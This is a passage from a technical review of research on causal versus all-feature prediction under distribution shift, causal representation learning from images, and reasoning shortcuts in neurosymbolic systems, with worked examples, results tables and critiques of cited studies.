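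The real data did not follow this pattern. In seven tasks, accuracy dropped significantly less with all features than with causal ones. The causal set had a clearly smaller drop only in the hospital mortality task, where its models predicted the more common outcome for everyone. The drops for all features and for arguably causal features were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks. This comparison is the strongest evidence against the causal hypothesis, because the arguably causal set should contain most of the direct causes in the table, yet using it did not make accuracy more stable.

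In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, models that used only those features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. A feature can carry information without changing the predicted class on its own. Suppose the chance of diabetes is 10% overall and 25% for people with high blood pressure. The best guess for someone with high blood pressure is still "no diabetes", but combining blood pressure with other features can push the estimated chance above 50%.

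IRM and the other four causal methods never outperformed standard models that used arguably causal features. Nastl and Hardt also tried causal discovery algorithms, which infer causes from data. Invariant causal prediction returned any causes in only one of six tasks, and the PC algorithm, an older method based on tests of independence, did so in four of 14. In the unemployment task, the PC algorithm classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more plausibly a result.

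### Checks and concessions

Mistakes in sorting the features could have distorted these comparisons, so Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models to check for them. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task. Subsets significantly beat the full set in only one task, ASSISTments, where a model predicts whether a student will answer a question correctly. Those subsets all lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. That skill is clearly a cause of whether the student answers correctly, so the exception does not support the causal hypothesis.

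An intensive-care study by researchers who favour causal methods had a similar result. *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care* (2025) presents a model that uses only causal variables and proves that it is optimal in the worst case. However, a version that also used non-causal variables did even better than the causal-only model when trained on patients aged 75 and under and tested on patients aged 76 and over.

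Nastl and Hardt write that their findings "don't contradict the theory". They dispute only that its assumptions hold in tables like these, and they think proponents should produce real datasets on which causal methods succeed. They also doubt that causal relationships are universal. Smaller classes may have improved teaching in Tennessee, for instance, but did much less in California. They suggest why using all features might work well. If domains differ only in how common each combination of features is, the best classifier in one domain is the best in every other, so developers should approximate that classifier as closely as they can.

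### Hidden confounders

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) attributes these results to variables missing from the tables. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that affects both the features and the outcome. If its distribution differs between domains, the relation between a feature and the outcome can change even when the feature causes the outcome.

Suppose an unmeasured factor U is 0 everywhere in one region and 10 everywhere in another, and that

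X := U + noise with variance 1
Y := X − 2U

Within each region, Y rises by one unit for every unit of X. But X averages 0 in the first region and 10 in the second, while Y averages 0 and −10, so a straight line through the pooled data has a slope of about −0.92. In a simulation of this kind, Reddy and colleagues found that ordinary regression produced a slope with the wrong sign, and that IRM and Group DRO behaved similarly. No single straight line in X is best in both regions, so a method that searches for one invariant line cannot find it.

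Reddy and colleagues restored the correct direction by also giving the model summary statistics of X for each domain. In the example, the average of X in a region equals U, so a model given this average can learn the rule Y = X − 2 × (regional average of X). The rule also works in a third region where U is 20, but using it there requires a batch of cases from that region, though not their outcomes. Another column that tracks U can help in a similar way, even if it is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome. For example, state economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps, so a column with information about those policies improves the prediction. This would explain why non-causal columns helped Nastl and Hardt's models.

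They support the argument with an equation about mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ)

Ŷ is the prediction, φ(X) is the features as the model represents them, and E is the domain. According to the equation, the information a prediction gives about the outcome equals the information the features give within a domain, minus the part the prediction doesn't use. Reddy and colleagues conclude that models should learn domain-specific relations as well as invariant ones.

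However, the equation does not hold for every hidden confounder. Suppose U is constant within each of two equally large domains, differs between them, and determines both X and Y. Then X provides 1 bit of information about Y in the pooled data, predicting it perfectly, but none within either domain, so the right-hand side is zero.

Their evidence of confounding in the real tables is also indirect. They found four kinds of distribution shift in each of eight datasets and took this as a sign of hidden confounding. But a change in the equation for Y together with a change in the features would produce the same four shifts. Some of the estimates are also impossible as reported. For seven datasets, the estimate of how much information the domain adds about the outcome once the features are known is between 1.88 and 2.13, but a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit.

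The accuracies that Reddy and colleagues report do not depend on this theory. The table gives average accuracy in new domains. XGBoost trains boosted decision trees, and V-REx, a method related to IRM, penalizes differences in error between domains.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.92% | 76.72% | 77.00% |
| Neural network | 69.70% | 73.84% | 73.29% |
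| Group DRO | 69.61% | 73.49% | 72.28% |
| IRM | 61.21% | 62.96% | 64.89% |
| V-REx | 56.62% | 63.53% | 63.06% |

All five methods do worst with only the causal features. Going from the arguably causal features to all features changes the results much less, and makes three methods slightly worse. Nastl and Hardt's conclusion therefore holds for XGBoost, the best model here, but not for every method. IRM and V-REx might score better with tuning, since these results are averages over five random choices of settings. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, a follow-up by Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues from the same group, attributes part of boosting's success to an ability to infer groupings of the data that remain stable under hidden confounding.

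If Reddy and colleagues are right, the causal approach fails on these tables because they lack the necessary variables. A model that could observe U would do best, as it did in their simulation. But they also argue that no finite set of columns can fully remove the ambiguity. They add that using everything a feature reveals within a domain may be undesirable where fairness matters, because some of that information may be sensitive.

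### When a few local cases are available

Nastl and Hardt trained their models without any cases from the new domain. A hospital that adopts a model can often do better by checking it on some of its own patients. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out when causal knowledge helps in that situation. It covers linear regression with many labelled cases from a source domain P and a small number, n_Q, from the target domain Q.

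Incomplete causal knowledge gives the hospital a list 𝓘 of feature sets that may be invariant. Each set I yields a predictor h_I trained on the source data, with average squared error R_Q(h_I) in the target domain. If I* is the best set, the margin of any other set is the extra error that it causes:

Δ_I = R_Q(h_I) − R_Q(h_I*)

The hospital can exploit its list if the smallest margin satisfies

Δ_I ≳ log|𝓘| / n_Q

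where |𝓘| is the number of candidate sets and ≳ means "at least, up to a constant factor". In words, each inferior candidate must be worse by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the number of local cases and grows slowly with the number of candidates. The source data must also be plentiful, and the features must not shift too far between P and Q.

The example is skin cancer, with two causes, labelled GP and SE, and two symptoms, MC and MT. The source and target populations differ in skin tone, which changes how MC appears, so a model trained on the source population should not use MC to predict in the target population. Nobody knows whether MT changes too. This leaves two candidate feature sets, {GP, SE} and {GP, SE, MT}. If MT is stable, including it should improve the prediction, because a symptom carries information that the causes lack.

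Suppose the causes alone give an error of 0.20 in the target population and adding MT lowers it to 0.15. The margin is 0.05 and log 2 is about 0.69, so the condition requires about 0.69/0.05 ≈ 14 local patients, ignoring the constant. If MT lowers the error by only 0.001, the number rises to about 690. If MT shifts strongly, the predictor that uses it will have a much larger error in the target population than the causes alone, and a few local patients will be enough to reject that predictor.

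Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this limit. With two candidates and unlimited source data, if the margin is below the threshold, no algorithm can reliably come closer to the better candidate's performance than about the margin itself. Ordinary cross-validation, which compares candidates on held-out local cases, may need a margin of order 1/√n_Q, which means about 400 patients for a margin of 0.05. Their procedure avoids this requirement by repeatedly narrowing the set of plausible candidates. In favourable settings, it reduces the number of local cases needed for an excess error of ε from the order of d/ε to the order of d, where d is the number of features.

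The result supports using causal knowledge to narrow the list of predictors worth trying, then using local data to choose among them. This is a more modest use than the one the worst-case guarantee supports. Kostin and colleagues also give two reasons why ERM often beats invariant predictors. Source data are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and those features may predict weakly in the place of interest.

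### Do the benchmarks contain harmful shifts?

A different reply is that the tests are too easy. In many benchmarks, models with higher accuracy in the training domains also have higher accuracy in new ones. If spurious correlations were misleading in a new domain, a model that had gained accuracy by learning them should lose accuracy there. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives the conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on these correlations, proves that the pattern disappears under those conditions, and finds that most leading datasets still show it.

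Their audit covers datasets from two collections, WILDS and DomainBed, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) used DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* and found that ERM matched specialized methods. Stanford HAI contrasts these datasets with a case where a shortcut is dangerous. A network trained to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to detect the chest tube that doctors insert after diagnosis, so it could miss patients who had not yet been treated.

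The objection applies at least partly to Nastl and Hardt's tables, because the feature sets that were more accurate in the training domains were usually more accurate in new ones too. But their data contained some harmful shifts, since anti-causal features alone did extremely badly in two tasks. The full set of features still had the highest accuracy in those tasks.

Averages can also hide failures within a dataset. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for coherent groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy in the training domains do worse, the reverse of the usual pattern. They found such groups, some containing more than half of a test set. A search for reversals will tend to find some, so finding them is weak evidence by itself, but groups of that size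 are hard to dismiss.

Researchers can easily build a test that ERM fails. In a simulation by Fokoué, a feature's correlation with the outcome changes sign in the new domain, where the predictor that uses all features has about 18 times its training error. But as in his theorem, the feature he labels causal is only a stable one, and does not appear in his equation for the outcome.

In a fair test, researchers choose the shift on causal grounds before they see how any model performs. Otherwise they could keep only the datasets on which ERM fails, and its failure would be as uninformative as its success on datasets without harmful shifts. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest using natural interventions such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt name two promising medical cases. One is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital, where a model trained on hospital records can go wrong because those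 records show outcomes after treatment. The other is predicting hospital deaths before and after a change in the clinical information system.

The choice of training domains matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) describes a version of the coloured-digit test with an extra domain in which colour was already reversed, though less strongly. With this domain included, standard methods' accuracy in the worst domain came much closer to their typical accuracy. A test therefore provides little information about the worst case when every held-out domain resembles some training domain.

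Yet causal methods such as IRM need varied training domains. *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* (Vuong, Vo and colleagues, 2025) shows that one common guarantee requires the training domains to cover every combination of causal and spurious factors, such as cows and camels on every background, and that nobody can verify this from a few domains. Test designers have to vary the spurious link enough during training for a method to detect it, and then change it further in the held-out domain. If they increased this further change in steps and reported each step separately, they could find the size of shift at which causal features begin to predict better, like the 1.41 units in the blood-test example. They could then check whether shifts of that size occur between real hospitals or regions.

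## Recovering causal variables from images

Nastl and Hardt could sort columns such as education and blood pressure into causes and effects because someone had already chosen and measured those variables. A photograph of a cow is a grid of pixels, and no single pixel stands for the cow or the grass. Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "causal representation learning" for attempts to discover causal variables from such raw data.

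Researchers assume that a few latent variables Z follow a structural causal model and that an unknown mixing function g turns them into an image, X = g(Z). A network has to recover the latent variables and the causal arrows between them from images alone or with some additional information. This goal is more ambitious than that of IRM, which is only to find a predictor that works in every domain.

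Images cannot show whether a length should be in centimetres or inches, or which variable should come first, so exact recovery is too much to ask. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of success:

Ẑⱼ = ψⱼ(Z_π(j)) for every j

Here Ẑ are the learned variables, π reorders the true ones, and each ψⱼ is an invertible function of a single variable. Each learned variable then corresponds to exactly one true variable. A weaker version requires only that blocks of learned variables correspond to blocks of true ones. For example, three learned variables might together determine the red, green and blue values of a lamp without separating them.

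### Why images alone are not enough

Suppose every image shows a square whose size S and brightness B vary independently, each with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate these two variables by 45 degrees:

A = (S − B)/√2
C = (S + B)/√2

A and C are also independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Since the square's size is S = (A + C)/√2 and its brightness is B = (C − A)/√2, a network that stores A and C can redraw every image perfectly. But enlarging the square by one unit at constant brightness changes both A and C by 0.71, so neither represents size. Rotating S and B by any other angle would give variables that work equally well. More images would not show which variables are the causal ones, because all these descriptions imply the same distribution of images.

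Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a general version in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. Any two or more independent latent variables with a probability density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that every new variable depends on every old one while the distribution stays the same. If the variables are not normal, the proof converts each of them to a normal variable, rotates, and converts back. A method can still succeed in practice, but only if real data has structure that matches the method's assumptions.

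Causal links between variables create a further ambiguity. If size S and brightness B follow S := U₁ and B := S + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent noise terms, a network can store U₁ and U₂ instead of S and B. Someone looking for causal arrows between the stored variables would find none, even though size affects brightness.

Locatello and colleagues also tested six leading methods of the time. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it from them. Most used a penalty to make these numbers more independent, but independence cannot distinguish S and B from A and C. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of simple images, with 50 random seeds for each setting. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well models separated the true factors. Method and penalty strength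 together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest.

The study found no reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. Models with better separation did not consistently learn later tasks from fewer examples. This is weak evidence against separation, though, because the methods seldom achieved it reliably. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) extended the study to more than 14,000 models and eight datasets and reached the same conclusions. The networks are now old, but the theorem doesn't depend on a network's size.

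### What can remove the ambiguity

Interventions can rule out the rotated variables. Suppose someone produces a second set of images in which the squares are two units larger on average, and a third in which they are two units brighter. Each change affects only one of S and B but shifts both A and C by 1.41. A learner who knows that each intervention targets a single variable can therefore reject A and C, even without knowing which variable it targets.

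The drawback is that every variable needs its own intervention. A method by Simon Buchholz and colleagues allows a non-linear mixing function, but assumes that the latent variables are related by linear equations with normally distributed noise. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), other results allow more general equations, or use pairs of images taken before and after an intervention with the noise terms held fixed. Such pairs are hard to obtain outside a simulator, because they amount to observing a counterfactual.

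Data from several domains can replace deliberate interventions if the latent variables' distributions differ enough between domains. *CausalVerse* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs correct domain labels and at least 2n + 1 domains when n latent variables change, or 11 domains for five variables.

Time order helps identify causal variables when causes act before their effects. CITRIS, a method for video by Phillip Lippe and colleagues, assumes variables influence each other only from one time step to the next. It also needs a record of which variable someone intervened on at each step. Other methods compare several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading. They recover only the variables the views share, as a group, not individually, and they assume each view preserves all the information about its own variables.

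Researchers can also restrict the model itself. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) lists results that rely on sparsity, meaning each variable directly affects only a few others. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) restricts the mixing function, but its proof requires independent latent variables, so it doesn't cover a case where size affects brightness.

Labels are the most direct remedy. In the example of the squares, a few images with known size and brightness would be enough to determine the angle of rotation. This works with so few labels only because no other ambiguity remains. Someone must also already know which variables matter and be able to measure them. Networks that pass concepts to logical rules have the same problem.

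### A test on a real light tunnel

Developers usually test these methods on synthetic data that satisfy the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) used a physical device instead. The device is a tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarizers, a camera, and sensors for light and angle. The true variables are the five settings the experimenters control: the red, green and blue intensities, and the polarizer angles θ₁ and θ₂.

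They drew the settings from causal models that met each method's assumptions, so only the physical process that turns settings into measurements could violate those assumptions. In this simple process, the light that passes through both polarizers is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂), apart from a small leak, so a difference of 45 degrees halves it and 90 degrees blocks nearly all of it. Brightness depends on the difference between the angles, but reflections at the edge of the image reveal each angle separately. A network trained with labels recovered all five settings from new images, so the images contained the necessary information.

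Buchholz and colleagues' method received 60,000 images from six conditions. Gamella and colleagues scored it with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each true variable with a learned one and averages the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The method scored 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator but only 0.285 on real ones. The number of wrong arrows in the causal graph, which has only ten pairs of variables, rose from 2 to an average of 7.6, and five runs gave very different graphs. The theory assumes that the same settings always produce the same image. In the real tunnel, the light flickers and the sensors add noise, which is probably why the method failed.

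CITRIS did badly even in the simulator. For correctly matched variables, its R² (the share of a variable's variance that the learned variables can predict) averaged 0.12 in the simulator and 0.09 in the tunnel. Gamella and colleagues had left out a model-selection step because it requires the true variables, which a user would not have.

A multiview method recovered the three colours as a block from photographs and light sensors. It failed to recover the polarizer angles from photographs and angle sensors, although those sensors measure the angles almost exactly. Only the part of the network that processed the sensor data learned the angles. Results in the simulator were similar, so noise does not explain this failure or CITRIS's.

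Gamella and colleagues tried many settings for the methods, repeated the developers' own synthetic experiments and consulted the developers, but they still could not rule out that CITRIS and the multiview method would have worked with a different architecture or more data. The test also does not show whether causes in the world follow the assumed equations, because the experimenters generated the tunnel's settings themselves. Still, a method that fails on five known variables in a closed tunnel is unlikely to find the causes in a hospital's X-rays.

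### Separate variables or mixed information

Chen and colleagues tested methods on realistic computer-generated scenes that did not satisfy all of the methods' assumptions. The table gives averages over three kinds of image: a ball on a slope, a cylinder pressing on a spring, and light passing between materials.

| Method | MCC | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained with labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Sufficient change (several domains) | 0.58 | 0.91 |
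| Contrastive learning | 0.43 | 0.97 |
| Multiview | 0.40 | 0.84 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.26 | 0.32 |

In the example of the squares, A and C determine size and brightness completely, so their R² is 1, but their MCC is only 0.71. A high R² with a low MCC means that the network has kept the information without separating the variables. The contrastive and multiview methods are only guaranteed to recover blocks of variables, so they did well by that standard. This may be enough for a predictor that needs all the information, but a designer who wants to keep grass from affecting a decision has to be able to separate it from the cow.

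On two video scenes, none of five methods had an MCC above about 0.25. When Chen and colleagues generated a new version of the spring scene with enough domains, the MCC of the sufficient-change method clearly improved. Incorrect domain labels could reduce that method's R² to about −6.8, far below the 0 it would get by always guessing the average.

These scores can also be too high. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) warns that standard scores mislead when latent variables affect each other. If size and brightness have a correlation of 0.9, a network that stores only size has an R² of 0.81 for brightness. *Who Guards the Guardians?* finds that every common score fails in at least one ordinary setting.

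### The methods of 2026

Newer work mostly changes which assumptions a method needs. *Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) assumes that latent variables, such as whether a ball is on part of a tray, have a few possible values, and recovers them from images of balls and trays. It can leave the direction of some causal arrows undetermined. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) is meant for biological data and requires knowing which variables each intervention targets. Its test against known variables uses rendered 3D objects. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) is mainly theoretical. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) starts from the internal representations of existing image generators, which could avoid training an encoder from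 scratch, but measuring its success still requires the true variables.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, address a different problem. A developer who wants a stable representation has to decide what should stay the same between domains, and the right choice depends on the causal structure. They consider three possibilities:

- If the label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, cases with the same label should have the same distribution of representations in every domain.
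- If features cause the label and share a hidden cause, the relation from representation to label should be the same in every domain, as in IRM.
- If a hidden factor affects both the label and some features, the representation itself should have the same distribution in every domain.

Their method measures how badly the current representation violates each condition. Calling these violations V₁, V₂ and V₃, it gives condition k the weight

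αₖ = exp(−βVₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−βVⱼ)

and penalizes mainly the violation with the largest weight. Suppose the violations are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.20. With β = 1, the weights are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.30, so training hardly favours any structure. With β = 50, the smallest violation gets a weight of 0.98. Training raises β gradually, because early estimates are unreliable.

Despite its name, the method only chooses among three simple structures. It does not recover separate latent variables or the graph between them. It also needs domains that differ in suitable ways, and its choice was unstable in Behnam and Wang's own tests with only two domains. It chose the correct structure at least 95% of the time on simulated data with three domains and 5,000 examples, and in 75% to 95% of runs on data generated from published causal networks.

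Behnam and Wang also ran a version of the coloured-digit test. Their method reached 45.2% accuracy in the reversed domain, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 21.3% for IRM. They present this as an improvement, but it is below the roughly 50% expected from guessing between the two classes, which suggests that the network still follows colour more than shape. IRM reached 66.9% in Arjovsky and colleagues' version, so the smaller training set or shared training budget here may have disadvantaged the baselines.

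The method did better on three collections from DomainBed, beating ERM by 2.1, 4.4 and 3.1 percentage points. Behnam and Wang chose the strength of its penalty by accuracy in the test domain, which a developer would not know, and ERM has no such penalty to tune. In the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, statistical tests rejected all three conditions whichever domain Behnam and Wang held out, so the chosen structure was only the closest fit.

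These gains came from ResNet18, a small image network by current standards, with its pretrained weights frozen. Behnam and Wang trained the whole network in only one case, in which their method scored 95.0% on photographs and ERM scored 95.1%. Photographs resemble the images ResNet18 had already learned from, which left little room for improvement, so the result might differ for sketches. The DomainBed scores are also averages, which can hide shortcuts, so they provide no evidence that causal representation learning reduces reliance on spurious correlations in models of the size now in use. The tests by Gamella and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues provide no such evidence either, because they measured only the recovery of known variables.

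## Logic layers on neural networks, and how they learn the wrong concepts

Causal representation learning has to discover which variables an image contains. Designers of neurosymbolic systems usually skip that step. They name the variables, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and write the rules that link them to a decision. The network still has to learn what a pedestrian looks like, and often its only feedback is whether the final decision was right, so it can learn the wrong concepts and still reach correct decisions.

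*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes an image and outputs a probability for each concept. A logic layer combines these probabilities with the rules to derive a label, such as "stop" or "go". During training, the error in the label passes back through the logic layer and changes the network's weights. Labeling the concepts in every image is expensive, so developers usually provide only the final label.

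The best-known system of this kind is DeepProbLog, which Robin Manhaeve and colleagues published in 2018. In simplified form, it computes the probability of a label y for an image x as

P(y | x) = Σ P(c | x), summed over every assignment c that gives y under the rules.

An assignment c gives a value to every concept. Suppose the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light and 0.2 for a pedestrian and treats them as independent. The rule is to stop if either is present.

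| Red light | Pedestrian | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | stop |
| no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | stop |
| no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | go |

The three assignments that lead to "stop" add up to 0.92.

The same formula determines what the network learns from this image. If r and p are the probabilities of a red light and a pedestrian, the probability of stopping is 1 − (1 − r)(1 − p). A small increase in r raises this probability by 0.8 times as much, while the same increase in p raises it by only 0.1 times as much. If the image actually shows a pedestrian and no red light, the correct label is still "stop". Training therefore pushes the probability of stopping from 0.92 towards 1, mainly by making the network more confident in a red light that isn't there.

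### Penalties, graded truth and guarantees

Semantic loss, which Jingyi Xu and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the rules only during training. It is the penalty from the earlier example of a pedestrian and a braking car. The network outputs both concepts and a label, and training minimizes

ordinary error + μ · (−ln Σ P(c | x)),

where the sum again covers the assignments that fit the correct label, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. With the probabilities above, the penalty is −ln 0.92 ≈ 0.08 if the correct label is "stop" and −ln 0.08 ≈ 2.53 if it is "go". After training, developers can discard the rules and run the network alone. This saves time and memory, but nothing then prevents the network from reporting a red light and choosing "go".

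Logic Tensor Networks, which d'Avila Garcez helped to develop, replace true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Developers have used these networks for driving rules and fairness rules. The words "and", "or" and "not" become arithmetic operations, and training raises the degree to which the outputs satisfy the rules. Each operation can be defined in several ways. If "red light" is true to degree 0.9 and "pedestrian" to degree 0.2, the default product version of "or" gives 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.18 = 0.92, the same as the probability. Taking the larger value gives 0.9, and adding the values with a cap at 1 gives 1.

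The choice of logical operations affects learning. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) trained networks to add handwritten digits, using different versions of these operations. The networks recognized 91.7% of individual digits with the product version, 87.5% with the capped sum and 82.9% with the version that takes the larger or smaller value. Graded truth can also treat logically equivalent rules differently. "Red light or red light" means the same as "red light", but if "red light" has a truth of 0.9, the product version gives "red light or red light" a truth of 0.99.

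These systems offer different guarantees. DeepProbLog gives a label zero probability if it contradicts the rules, so it never outputs an invalid one. The same holds for abductive learning, which searches for the concepts closest to the network's prediction that would explain the correct label, then trains the network on them. Semantic loss guarantees valid outputs only if the penalty reaches exactly zero, and even then only on the training images. Logic Tensor Networks use the rules to choose a label, but Marconato and colleagues note that they can still produce an inconsistent output when the most probable concepts already violate a rule.

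As with a shield, even a full guarantee covers only what the network reports, not what is actually on the road.

### The cost of exact reasoning

DeepProbLog's sum can have a huge number of terms. BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images used to test such systems, has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow about 2.1 million assignments. In general, computing the sum exactly is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which no known algorithm can do efficiently for every formula.

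When two numbers are added, the number of possible inputs grows quickly with their length. Two one-digit numbers have 100 possible combinations, two four-digit numbers have 100 million, and two fifteen-digit numbers have 10³⁰. Yet a child can add fifteen-digit numbers by working one column at a time and carrying a 1 where necessary. Each column has only 200 cases, because each of its two digits has ten possible values and the carry is 0 or 1. Fifteen columns have 3,000 cases in total if the program stores each column's result and reuses it.

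DeepProbLog tries to reduce the computation in this way by translating the rules into a circuit, a network of additions and multiplications that computes repeated parts of the sum only once. According to Marconato and colleagues, this makes practical tasks feasible. The worst case remains, because some rules have no small circuit. Other systems approximate the sum. Logic Tensor Networks and abductive learning avoid it, but their training gets stuck more easily in poor solutions.

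### Correct labels from misread digits

In a standard test called MNIST-Add, the network receives two handwritten digits and has to output their sum. It is never given labels for the individual digits. Suppose every training example is either a 4 and a 5 labeled 9, or a 3 and a 2 labeled 5. The network could learn to read the digits correctly, but it could also learn to read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. The logic layer would then compute 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5, matching both labels.

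This is a reasoning shortcut. Two digits can add up to 9 in ten ways and to 5 in six ways, so 60 readings fit the data and only one is correct. More images of the same pairs would not help, but Marconato and colleagues show that two new kinds of example would be enough. A pair of 5s labeled 10 forces the network to read 5 correctly, and therefore also 4. A 5 and a 3 labeled 8 then makes it read 3 correctly, and therefore also 2.

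The driving rule has a similar problem. Either a pedestrian or a red light requires the car to stop, so a network that reports every pedestrian as a red light, and every red light as a pedestrian, is still always right about when to stop. Here, even data with every combination of pedestrians and traffic lights would not expose the mistake.

The mistake matters once the rule changes. Suppose a manufacturer takes a network that always led to the right decision under the old rule and puts it into an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency as long as nobody is on the road. A pedestrian steps out, and the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian. The logic layer applies the new rule correctly to this output, so the ambulance drives on.

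Wrong concepts also undermine less dramatic uses, such as explanation and verification. If someone asks why the car stopped for a pedestrian, the system will cite a red light that doesn't exist. An engineer may prove that the car always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is active, but the proof is of little use if that concept detects traffic lights.

Marconato and colleagues think systems with reasoning shortcuts can still be useful. Wrong concepts do no harm if a developer needs only accurate, valid labels for the same kind of data under the same rules. But people often choose neurosymbolic systems for readable explanations or reusable concepts, and shortcuts undermine both.

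### Why labels may never be enough

The rules themselves are one reason networks learn the wrong concepts. Let C₁ and C₂ be two yes-or-no concepts, each worth 1 if present and 0 if absent. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, the four combinations give the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3, so each label matches exactly one combination. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three of the four combinations give the same label, so the network can mistake one of these for another and still predict the label correctly.

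The number of possible shortcuts grows quickly with the number of concepts. With only pedestrians and red lights, three combinations lead to "stop". A sufficiently flexible network could report each of them as any of the three, which gives 3³ = 27 possibilities, 26 of them shortcuts. If we add green lights, and the car may go only when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian, seven of the eight combinations lead to "stop" and the number of possibilities rises to 7⁷, or 823,543. These counts don't measure how likely a network is to learn each one.

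In 2024, Xiao-Wen Yang and colleagues proved an impossibility result about this ambiguity. They measure how informative a set of rules is by counting how many combinations of concepts a label rules out on average. In the example with green lights, "go" rules out seven combinations and "stop" rules out one, so the average is four if half the images have each label. The maximum is seven, reached when every label leaves only one combination. Their theorem is that whenever the average is below the maximum, some concept extractor has no error on the labels and an unlimited error on the concepts. They measure concept error as the average of −ln P(correct concepts), which is infinite if the network gives the correct concepts a probability of zero.

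Like Rosenfeld and colleagues' result about IRM, this proves that a bad solution exists, but not that training will find it. It also assumes that the network can learn any relation between images and concepts. Restricting the network can remove the problem. In MNIST-Add, a developer can apply the same digit reader to each image separately, so that the reader has to interpret a 4 the same way wherever it appears. Kaifu Wang, Efthymia Tsamoura and Dan Roth showed in 2023 that with such a reader, the full addition task has no shortcuts, because pairs of identical digits (0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on) all have different sums.

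They also bounded the error on individual digits. For k images per example, this error is at most of the order of the label error raised to the power 1/k. For two images this is a square root, so a label error of 1% still allows a digit error of the order of 10%. The restriction isn't sufficient for every rule. If the label indicates only whether two binary digits differ, a network that swaps 0 and 1 still gets every label right.

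The driving task is harder to restrict in this way. A system would first have to separate the pedestrian from the traffic light in the image, using hand-drawn boxes or another network that can make mistakes of its own.

### Measured concepts, and the effect of a few labels

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measured how often these systems learn the intended concepts. They used three tasks from rsbench, a suite of tests for reasoning shortcuts:

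- MNIST-EvenOdd asks for the sum of two digits but includes only some of the possible pairs.
- Kand-Logic asks whether coloured shapes form a pattern, with the shapes and colours as concepts.
- BDD-OIA asks which actions a car may take, with the reasons for them as concepts.

When training covers only a limited set of sums, a network can misread the digits in many ways and still get the sums right. If it sees only 0 + 6 and 2 + 8, it can read the first pair as two 3s and the second as two 5s. On MNIST-EvenOdd, DeepProbLog and semantic loss each identified only 8% of the digits correctly, slightly worse than guessing, and Logic Tensor Networks identified 13%. DeepProbLog left about two thirds of the available digit values unused, a sign that it was reading different digits as the same value.

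As a remedy, Andolfi and Giunchiglia anchor each concept to a few labelled images. A network turns every image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of the labelled examples of a concept is its prototype, and the probability of a concept depends on the squared distance d² from a new image to each prototype:

P(concept j | image) = exp(−dⱼ²) / Σᵢ exp(−dᵢ²)

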